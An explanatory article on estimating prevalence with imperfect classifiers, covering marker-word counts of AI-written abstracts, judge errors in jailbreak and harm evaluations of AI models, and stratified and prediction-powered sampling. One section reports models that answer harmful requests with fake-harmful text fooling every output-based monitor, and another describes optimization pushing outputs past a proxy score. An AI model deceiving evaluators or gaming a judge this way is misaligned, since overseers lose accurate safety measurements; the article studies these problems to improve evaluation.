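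Geng and Trotta attribute the drop in the use of "delve" to writers changing their behavior. Someone who had read that "delve" is a sign of AI writing might delete it or choose a different output, but would be unlikely to do the same for "significant". The timing supports this explanation. Other researchers had suggested that the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o caused the drop, but that release came in May, probably too late to explain it, because a new model takes time to affect published abstracts. Evasion also takes very little effort. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four marker words, it used them much less, though it still used them sometimes.

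By 2026, however, the models had changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a large conference on human–computer interaction, found that "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 tokens in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. The paper attributes the declines to newer models, on the grounds that only some of the words became less common. That isn't decisive, since authors who avoided only the words best known as signs of AI writing would produce a similar pattern.

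*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Lee asked three models to write English abstracts from the titles of old Korean articles, then checked the abstracts for 33 words widely reported as markers of LLM writing. All 59 abstracts from a model released in December 2024 contained at least one of the words. Two 2026 models wrote 99 abstracts each, and only 40% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 26% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna contained one. The list's sensitivity to model-written text had therefore fallen by more than half. No author had edited any of the abstracts, so deliberate avoidance by authors can't explain the drop.

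Real abstracts show what this does to a count. In Korean journals, the share of English abstracts with a word from the old list rose from about 10% before 2023 to 41% in 2025, then fell to 32% in 2026. Meanwhile, the share with a word from a newer list of 47 rose from 49% to 64%. Lee chose the newer words using half of the journals and counted them in the other half, so chance alone shouldn't have inflated the second figure. Putting the 2026 shares into the adjusted count, with the false positive rate taken from abstracts before ChatGPT, gives:

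| Word list | 2026 abstracts with a listed word | Model used to measure sensitivity | Sensitivity | Implied share of AI-written abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old, 33 words | 32% | December 2024 model | 100% | 24% |
| Old, 33 words | 32% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 71% |
| Old, 33 words | 32% | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | Over 100% |
| New, 47 words | 64% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 80% |
| New, 47 words | 64% | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% | 82% |

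An analyst who had calibrated the old list on the older model would have reported a fall from 34% in 2025 to 24% in 2026, even though AI writing was probably still spreading. With current sensitivities, the new list gives about 80%, while the old list's estimates are very unstable because its J is now so small. With only 99 test abstracts, the 71% could plausibly be anything from 54% up. The levels also assume that authors had models write abstracts from scratch. Translating a Korean abstract with a model leaves fewer marker words, so if many authors did that, the true share could be higher than the table suggests.

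So authors probably caused much of the first drop in "delve", and changes in the models caused at least part of the later decline. An old word list undercounts in both cases. If only the models have changed, an analyst can correct for this by generating text with the current models and measuring sensitivity again. This won't work if authors are removing the listed words by hand, because the new model text will contain words that authors delete before publication. The measured sensitivity will then be too high and the estimated prevalence too low.

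Hand editing can also distort comparisons between groups. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI was used in 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. Kobak's earlier paper raises the possibility that native speakers use models just as often but are better at noticing and removing unnatural words. To explain the whole gap, native speakers would have to remove every marker word from about half of their AI-assisted papers. That seems like a lot, but such editing could explain part of the gap, and word counts alone can't show how much.

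### Choosing words that authors leave alone

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) responded to the first drop by discarding the words whose use had fallen after the publicity. For each remaining group of words, Gray took the fastest yearly growth between 2017 and 2022, projected it forward two years, and counted the papers above that projection. For papers with at least two of eight marker words, the excess was about 12% of all papers published in 2024. As a check, Gray did the same for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no obvious reason for models to overuse, and found an excess of only 0.6%.

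Gray also suggests tracking words that models underuse. An author can easily delete "delve", but restoring the ordinary words a model left out means rewriting sentences. That makes underuse hard to change, like the malware links in the earlier spam example.

Tracking such words protects better against evasive authors than against new models. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found in *Beyond Via* that the word "together" first became much rarer in arXiv abstracts and then rapidly more common, probably because older models used it less than human authors do and newer models use it more. For a count based on that word, J would have gone from negative to positive, and when it passed through zero the count would have carried no information about how much of the text was AI-written.

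## How do optimized outputs distort safety evaluations of AI models?

To measure how often an AI model gives harmful answers, a tester sends it prompts and runs a judge over the outputs. The share that the judge labels harmful is the reported harm rate, or the attack success rate when the prompts are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the model's safety training. Both figures are flagged shares, so a judge's errors distort them just as a classifier's errors distort a count of scam ads.

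False positives matter much more when testers try each prompt many times and record a success if the judge flags any output. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand. With one attempt per prompt, the reported success rate is 0.1%. With 1,000 attempts it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%. These figures assume the judge's errors are independent. In practice the errors tend to cluster on certain prompts, which makes the inflation smaller.

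Training and selection can both optimize outputs against a judge without anyone intending it. Training also gives each model its own style, so a judge can make different errors on two models that an evaluator wants to compare.

### Training against a similar classifier

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to stop a DeepMind language model from writing toxic text. They removed documents that Perspective API scored as toxic from its training data, steered its writing away from toxicity, and generated up to four candidates for each output, keeping one that another toxicity classifier scored low. They then used Perspective API to measure the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. With all three methods combined, that share fell from 44% to 1% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones.

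The last step used a different classifier to avoid evaluating Perspective API's filtering with Perspective API itself. But both classifiers were trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, so they probably shared some errors.

Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen. However, after the strongest detoxification, most outputs that still scored as likely toxic were false positives. In one version of the model, 30% of outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

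Precision falls with prevalence even if the classifier's error rates stay the same, so some of this loss was expected, and the ratings don't prove that detoxification changed those error rates. They do show that the score had become a poor measure of the remaining toxicity, and Welbl and colleagues couldn't tell whether lowering it further would reduce toxicity. The score was also misleading for comparisons between groups. When they prompted a detoxified model with tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English, the classifier-based toxicity rates were 22% and 14%, but human raters found similarly low toxicity in both sets of outputs.

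Later experiments measured how a score and the quality it stands for come apart as optimization continues. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the second method, the gold score followed

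R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it held for up to 60,000.

Part of the gap arises because, if a score is the true quality plus an independent error, choosing the highest score favours large positive errors as well as high quality. When both are normally distributed with the same variance, an output that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better. Under these assumptions, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall, so the observed fall must have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution or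 features that stop correlating with quality at extreme values.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of feedback behind the proxy. With M comparisons in its training data and a limit of K on the divergence, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K is well above log M, further optimization can't add much and may do harm. Increasing the feedback from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both studies use another AI model's score as the "truth", so they don't show how quickly a proxy diverges from human judgement.

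A safety evaluation shouldn't measure a model with a score that was used to train it. The score would look the same whether the model had become safer or its harmful outputs had shifted to kinds the judge misses.

### Keeping the highest-scoring outputs

Selection can raise or lower a measured harm rate. If a developer discards every answer that a classifier flags, the harm rate measured with the same classifier will be zero, even though the harmful answers it missed remain. A tester who searches for harmful outputs by keeping the answers that a classifier flags also keeps its false positives, which raises the measured rate.

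In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check the outputs that such searches collect. They used five attack methods on four open-weight models, with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for safety tests. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The paper reports that 78% were harmful and 22% harmless, but these figures appear to be swapped, because its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. By those counts, nearly four in five of the labelled outputs were false positives.

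The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced set of 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For one judge on one model's outputs, a random harmful output scored higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Multiplying the reported success rates by the judge's precision greatly reduced them. In one comparison, the method that relies most on repeated sampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest. People also did not find outputs from later in an attack's search more harmful than earlier ones. This may be partly because StrongREJECT had probably already filtered out most refusals from the early outputs.

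The near-chance accuracy is weaker evidence about judges in general than the paper's title suggests. Every harmless output in the test was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, so the test was especially hard for any judge with similar weaknesses. For example, suppose a tester has 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful, and a first judge wrongly flags 475 of the harmless ones. A second judge catches 95% of harmful outputs, repeats 85% of the first judge's false alarms and adds none of its own. On a balanced sample of outputs that the first judge flagged, the second is right only 55% of the time. On all 10,000 it is right 96% of the time, and its J is 0.91. Schwinn and colleagues do show that judges can do very badly on outputs found by a search, and a success rate based on searching depends on how well the judge classifies those outputs.

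Their design also doesn't measure how many harmful outputs the judge missed. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed, because most were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. That was sensible for studying false positives, but the labels can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision corrects only for false positives, so if the judge catches half of the harmful outputs, the true rate is twice the corrected one. Labelling a few hundred random unflagged outputs would have limited how large the missed share could be. If none of 300 were harmful, for example, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of all unflagged outputs were.

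Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged outputs for each request before declaring success. At a precision of 22%, ten flagged outputs would include at least one genuine success 92% of the time if errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, since a request that leads to harmless but alarming answers can trigger the same false positive ten times. Reading the flagged outputs would be more reliable.

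They also propose testing only the 41 requests that judges did best on, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But this changes the population being measured. A model could do well on those requests and badly on the ones that are hard to judge, which may include some of the subtler harms.

### How much depends on the choice of judge

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compares judges on 596 outputs that each have labels from three people, including outputs that the judges pass. This makes it possible to measure recall. The published figures imply that about 270 of the outputs, or 45%, were harmful, and that the four judges would have reported these harm rates:

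| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported harm rate | Multiplied by precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's dedicated classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

Every row uses the same outputs, so the judges account for all of the difference. Correcting for precision works well for the dedicated classifier, which flags too much, but doesn't help with the two Qwen judges, which miss most of the harm.

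Even for the classifier, the correction works only because the precision comes from the same outputs. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless outputs. If it kept the same error rates on a safer model with 1% harmful outputs, it would flag 17% of all outputs. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would lower that only to 14%, while the adjusted count would give 1%.

Gao used small judges and didn't tune their prompts, so better judges may have much higher recall. Gao also found that changing an output can reverse a judge's verdict even when the harmful content remains intact, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for outputs optimized to influence the judge.

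*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports similar gaps in attack success rates. With the same judging prompt, one attack had a success rate of 8%, 68% or 84%, depending on which of three language models was the judge. Another attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. The judge also took part in each attack, so each figure comes from a separate run with its own outputs, and some of the difference may reflect how much harm each run really produced. Gao's comparison is better evidence of the effect of the judge alone, although it can't show what happens when the judge also influences the outputs.

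Davis and colleagues propose a different method, in which a language model infers the request from the response alone and then compares that inferred request with the original. This narrowed the 8–84% range to 64–86%, and the scores were closer to human labels on two benchmarks. But the method misses a lot of harm. On responses that did fulfil a harmful request, its average error was between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between judges can't replace measuring their sensitivity, because judges that miss the same half of the harm will agree on a rate that is half the true one.

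### Comparing models with borrowed error rates

An inaccurate judge can still show which of two models is better if its error rates are the same on both. The difference in flagged shares is then J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) times the true difference, which is too small but has the right sign. Even a small difference in error rates between the models can reverse the sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones. A new system raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%, but the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points because the judge accepts only 87% of the new system's good outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 87%, an evaluator would need about 1,800 labelled good outputs from each system.

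In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler shows what can happen when an evaluator measures a judge's errors on one model and uses them to correct the results for another. The experiment is about exam questions, where an answer key supplies the truth, and not about harm. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large then judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the right choice. The positive class is a right answer, so sensitivity here is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The results for biology were:

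| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Share judged right | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | −0.242 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.652 | 0.605 | +0.047 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 |
| Accuracy corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |

Gemma was the better model, but the judge rejected a quarter of its correct answers and almost none of Qwen's, so Gemma scored lower in the raw count. Using Qwen's error rates to correct both models' scores widened this false gap. When both models share one pair of rates, the correction divides the raw gap by J, which gave −0.127 / 0.382, or about −0.33. The 95% interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, entirely below zero even though Gemma was better.

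Using each model's own error rates gave an estimated gap of −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to +0.528. The interval contains the true value but is too wide to help choose between the models. This is expected with a J of 0.094, because the variance of an adjusted count grows as J shrinks. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that used labels from both models, gave +0.149. This estimate had the correct sign but was three times the true gap, and its interval, from +0.059 to +0.237, narrowly excluded the true value.

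Fiedler also derives the bias from borrowing. In the notation used here, if model A is the one being measured and the error rates come from model B, a large sample gives an error of

[θ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − θ)(f_A − f_B)] / J_B

where θ is the true rate for model A. For Gemma in biology this comes to −0.46, which accounts for most of the actual error of −0.52.

When harm is rare, the difference in false positive rates is the main source of distortion. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers 1% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% on both. It wrongly flags 2% of the first chatbot's harmless answers and 3% of the second's, perhaps because the second discusses dangers more openly. If both results are corrected with the first chatbot's error rates, the estimates are 1% and 2.3%, so a difference of one percentage point in the false positive rate makes the second chatbot look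 more than twice as harmful.

These results are hard to reconcile with an unqualified reading of the abstract of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which states that the adjusted estimate remains unbiased under distribution shift between the calibration and test data. That claim could encourage an evaluator to calibrate on one model and reuse the result for the next. However, the paper proves only that the estimate remains unbiased under label shift, in which the judge's error rates stay the same. Its simulation varies the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75% but keeps the error rates fixed, so it doesn't test what happens when they change.

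Fiedler used the same judge and prompt for both models, the condition Lee and colleagues rely on to keep error rates constant. The error rates still differed, because they depend on the answers as well as the judge.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference, ΔJ, with its confidence interval. In biology, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.456 to −0.125, a clear warning against sharing calibration. Mathematics gave no such warning, because the values of J were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Yet borrowing Qwen's error rates there turned a true gap of +0.003 into −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

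ΔJ can be exactly zero even when sharing fails badly. If a judge flags both harmful and harmless outputs from one model at rates five points higher, its J doesn't change, but with the example classifier's J of 0.78, the borrowed correction overstates that model's harm rate by 6.4 points. Evaluators should therefore compare s and f separately, and Fiedler's checklist includes reporting both. This requires labelled outputs from every model, so much of the saving from borrowing is lost.

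### Outputs that only sound harmful

Some models cause false positives on their own. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models answer some harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested.

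Whether it is an error to label a convincing fake as harmful depends on the definition of harm. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to rate whether the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a convincing fake would count as harmful in their data. That is reasonable for measuring a model's willingness to help. But if θ is the share of outputs that would give someone real assistance, the same answer is a false positive, and a labeller may need expert knowledge to see that it wouldn't work.

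More capable models were better at producing such answers, although the tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family. A judge's false positive rate could rise from one generation of models to the next. An evaluator who kept using the old rate would then report increasing harm even if the share of outputs that could really help someone stayed the same. Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the fakes with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, but outside testers who see only the outputs can't use them.

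## Why do fresh random labels keep an estimate valid?

The corrections described so far reuse something from old data, such as a pair of error rates, a calibration curve or a word list, and they fail when it no longer fits the current population. A random sample of the current population, labelled by people, doesn't rely on old data. Suppose an analyst draws 5,000 of the example platform's million items at random and reviewers find 50 harmful ones. The estimated prevalence is 1%, regardless of how the harmful items are worded or what scores the classifier gives them.

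Statisticians call this design-based estimation. It treats the content as fixed and only the choice of items for the sample as random. Because the analyst controls that choice, the likely size of the error follows from the sampling method alone. However much producers adapt before the draw, they can't change an item's chance of selection, although they may change the prevalence or the classifier's errors.

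For a simple random sample of n labels and a prevalence of θ, the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). With 5,000 labels and a prevalence of 1%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

### Unequal chances of selection

The items don't all need the same chance. Let a_i be the probability that item i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if reviewers find it harmful and 0 if they don't. In a population of N items, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate is

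θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ y_i / a_i

where the sum covers the sampled items. An item with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 items. A harmful item adds 1/a_i to the sum with probability a_i and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly 1. The whole sum therefore averages out at the true number of harmful items.

This argument holds only if the analyst knows every a_i and every a_i is above zero, because an item with no chance of selection can never contribute to the estimate. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so an analyst can use even a bad one to set the probabilities without biasing the estimate.

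The simplest way to do this is to divide the population into flagged and unflagged items and draw a random sample from each, which is called stratified sampling. If W₁ and W₀ are the two groups' shares of the population, and ȳ₁ and ȳ₀ are the harmful shares of their samples, then

θ̂ = W₁ȳ₁ + W₀ȳ₀

and the variance, with n₁ and n₀ labels in the two groups, is

W₁² ȳ₁(1 − ȳ₁)/n₁ + W₀² ȳ₀(1 − ȳ₀)/n₀

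A simple random sample of 5,000 would contain only about 139 flagged items, although the flagged group holds 80% of the harm. If the analyst instead labels 2,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged items, the standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.085 points. Matching that with a simple random sample would take about 13,600 labels. The best split, about 1,100 flagged and 3,900 unflagged, lowers the standard error only slightly further, to 0.080 points.

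Now suppose producers halve the classifier's sensitivity, with prevalence still at 1%. The average results are:

| | s = 0.80 | s = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful items among 2,000 flagged labels | 576 | 336 |
| Items that each one represents | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Harmful items among 3,000 unflagged labels | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Items that each one represents | 324 | 325 |
| Estimated harmful items on the platform | 10,000 | 10,000 |
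| Standard error of prevalence, in points | 0.085 | 0.14 |

The estimate is still right on average, because the harmful items that left the flagged group are now in the unflagged one. But the standard error is now that of a simple random sample, so the classifier no longer makes the estimate more precise. If harm had also doubled, the stratified estimate would average 2%, whereas the adjusted count gave 0.97%.

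In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) apply stratified sampling to the EU law's requirement that platforms report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall, because almost any system looks accurate when harm is rare. They built a keyword filter for 1.7 million comments on news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

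To measure recall, people have to label comments that the filter passed. In this test, 4.1% of those were toxic. By the standard formula, estimating that share to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,200 random labels, and estimating a share of 0.1% equally precisely would take about 96,000. Sorting the comments in the test into strata by a second classifier's scores cut the labels needed by up to half.

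### Why every stratum needs a minimum

Labeling too few unflagged items can make the estimate imprecise, even though flagged items are much more likely to be harmful. Suppose the analyst labels 4,900 flagged items and only 100 unflagged ones, and sensitivity has fallen to 0.40. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.76 points, more than five times that of a simple random sample.

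Individual results are worse than you would expect from that number. About 54% of such samples contain no harmful unflagged items, and the analyst then estimates prevalence at 0.40%. For these samples, the variance formula treats the unflagged group as perfectly clean and gives a standard error of 0.013 percentage points. So in more than half of cases, the analyst would report less than half of the true prevalence, with a very narrow interval. If the sample contains one harmful unflagged item, the estimate rises to about 1.4%.

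When a random sample of n unflagged items contains no harmful ones, an upper limit on the harmful share is a better summary than an estimate of zero. If a share q of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3% if 100 sampled items are all labeled harmless, and about 0.1% if 3,000 are.

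If true prevalence is 0.1% and the classifier still has its original error rates, an analyst who labels 3,000 unflagged items has a 54% chance of finding no harmful ones. The upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged items is then 0.1%, as large as the prevalence the analyst is trying to measure. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 labels with no harmful items among them.

Every stratum therefore needs a minimum sampling rate, which the analyst should base on how much harm the stratum could hide rather than how much it held last time. Wei and colleagues use a mild version of this safeguard. They label a small pilot sample in each stratum, add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to it, and use the results to divide the remaining labels among the strata. A stratum with no harmful items in its pilot therefore still receives some labels. A fixed minimum is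 safer when producers are trying to get into the unflagged group, because two imaginary items have little effect on the results of a large pilot that found no harm before the producers adapted.

### Prediction-powered inference

Stratified sampling uses the classifier to choose which items to label. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead uses the classifier's count of the whole population, then measures how far off that count is with a random labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give an estimator for means that in the notation used here is

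θ̂ = p + (1/n) × Σ (y_i − z_i)

where z_i is 1 if the classifier flags labelled item i and 0 if it doesn't. In the running example, 5,000 random labels would include about 99 false alarms and 10 misses. The correction is (10 − 99)/5,000, or −1.78 points, and 2.78% − 1.78% = 1%.

The estimate is unbiased for any classifier because the labelled sample has, on average, the same flagged share as the population, p. These shares cancel and leave the average of y_i, which is θ. If harm doubles while sensitivity halves, the flagged share is 2.76% and the sample contains about 98 false alarms and 60 misses. The correction shrinks to −0.76 points and the estimate is 2%, even if the analyst doesn't notice the change.

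Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, and the 2023 paper extends the idea to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. The paper also reports that showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with PPI and 449 without.

Plain PPI can be less precise than ignoring the classifier when the harm is rare, unlike spiral galaxies, which are common. In the running example, its standard error is 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the labels alone. This is because the 5,000 labeled items include about 50 harmful ones but about 109 classifier errors, and the number of errors varies more from sample to sample.

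Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ, on the classifier's contribution:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p − z̄)

Here ȳ and z̄ are the harmful and flagged shares of the labelled sample. Setting λ to 0 uses the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The bracketed term averages zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. In practice the analyst estimates the λ that minimises the variance, which adds almost no bias in large samples.

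For a classifier that only flags or passes items, Chen and colleagues show that the best λ is close to the difference in harmful share between flagged and unflagged items. In the running example, this is 28.8% − 0.2%, or about 0.29, and the standard error falls to 0.12 points. They also show that in large samples, using this λ is equivalent to estimating the harmful shares of flagged and unflagged items from the labelled sample and weighting them by the sizes of the two groups. PPI++ is therefore very close to stratified sampling, except that stratified sampling also lets the analyst put more labels where they help most, which accounts for the rest of the improvement, from 0.12 to 0.085 points.

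With 5,000 fresh labels and a true prevalence of 1%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Method | s = 0.80 | s = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Adjusted count, with s and f from the same labels | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| PPI | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| PPI++ | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Stratified, 2,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged | 0.085 | 0.14 |

PPI also requires a classifier that didn't learn from the labels used to correct it. A classifier usually makes fewer errors on its own training items than on new ones, so a correction based on those items would be too small. An analyst who has to train a classifier could use some labels for training and the rest for correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a method for training and correcting with the same set of labels, and finds it consistently more precise than splitting them.

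### Old labels and fresh ones

Two papers on language-model judges recommend different methods, and both are right because they assume different sources of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues, recommends the adjusted count because it still works under a shift between calibration and test data, while PPI becomes biased. Chen and colleagues recommend PPI or PPI++ because both are more precise than the adjusted count.

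Lee and colleagues consider a calibration set labelled in advance and reused as new batches of answers arrive. True accuracy varies between batches, but the judge's error rates stay the same. The PPI correction depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on those rates, so an old correction is wrong when the mix changes. With the judge from their main simulation, PPI estimates a true accuracy of 50% as 40% if only a quarter of the calibration answers were correct, and as 60% if three-quarters were.

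Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled items are a random subset of the data being evaluated, and they leave shifts between the two to future work. When the labelled items are chosen at random, both methods give the right answer on average, so it is sensible to choose between them based on precision.

On the example platform, suppose the old labels date from when prevalence was 1% and sensitivity was 0.80. After prevalence doubles to 2%, the average estimates are:

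| What else changed | Adjusted count, old labels | PPI, old labels | Either method, fresh labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.00% | 1.78% | 2.00% |
| Sensitivity halved | 0.97% | 0.98% | 2.00% |

Lee and colleagues' argument applies to the first row, where the adjusted count is clearly the better way to reuse old labels. It does not protect the estimate in the second row, which illustrates adaptation. In that case, the choice of formula makes little difference, and the analyst needs new labels.

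Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using a random 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for the adjusted count, which is too wide to be useful for a win rate. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ did far better than the adjusted count here, but using the judges doesn't seem to have saved any human work.

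### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on the savings. They consider a random sample of true labels, any number of judge verdicts, and any unbiased way of combining the two for yes-or-no scores. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, the judge can stretch the labels by a factor of at most

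1 / (1 − ρ²)

More verdicts can't raise this ceiling. PPI++ reaches it when verdicts far outnumber labels, so a more sophisticated formula can't exceed it either.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, so such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. This limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, judges could have reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less, except when strong judges assessed a much weaker model.

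In a safety evaluation, the model "succeeds" when its answer is harmless. The condition is then met if the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model gives harmful answers, which is likely when harm is rare. The example classifier is wrong about 2.2% of items and harm affects 1%, so the limit applies. PPI++ actually increases the effective number of labels by a factor of 1.29, so 5,000 labels with it give about the same precision as 6,400 without it.

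A more accurate judge can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, the maximum reduction in labels rises to a factor of 2/ε. To cut labels tenfold, the judge must be wrong about at most 0.2% of answers when prevalence is 1%, and at most 0.02% when prevalence is 0.1%. Even that accuracy doesn't guarantee the saving. High agreement with the labels is not, by itself, evidence of a saving. When 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the labels 99% of the time but saves no labels.

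The stratified sample in the running example was as precise as a random sample with 2.7 times as many labels. It could exceed the limit because the limit assumes that every item has the same chance of being labeled, whereas stratified sampling uses the classifier to choose which items people label. Dorner and colleagues mention this exception, and find that adding PPI to a stratified sample of a frontier model's answers rarely gains more than another factor of two.

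### Sampling where the classifier is unsure

An analyst can take the same idea further and give every item its own chance of selection. This is a form of importance sampling, in which the analyst draws informative items more often and gives them less weight. Combining the weights with PPI gives

θ̂ = (1/N) × [ Σ z_i + Σ (y_i − z_i) / a_i ]

where the first sum covers the whole population and the second covers the labelled items, and z_i can now be a score instead of a flag. With equal chances this is plain PPI. It is unbiased for the same reason as before, because dividing by a_i makes each item's correction average out at y_i − z_i.

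*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses a model to choose which items to label, concentrating labels where the model's predictions are uncertain and relying on the predictions where they are more certain. The resulting confidence intervals are valid for any model, and on survey, census and protein data the method needed far fewer labels than methods that fix the sample in advance. For calibrated scores, the best selection probability for an item is proportional to √(r(1 − r)), where r is its score. An item with a score of 0.5 is therefore about 11 times as likely to be labeled as one with a score of 0.002.

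Confidence is a poor guide for sampling when producers are trying to fool the classifier. A well-disguised scam gets a confidently low score, so this method would rarely select it. If a scam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection does enter the sample, it counts as 10,000 items and raises the example platform's estimate by one percentage point.

The same weakness appears even when no one is trying to exploit it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call active inference brittle when those scores are noisy, and they learn from data how to convert the scores into sampling probabilities that minimize variance. That should help when scores are unreliable, but it would help less if producers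 changed their content after the analyst had learned the sampling rule.

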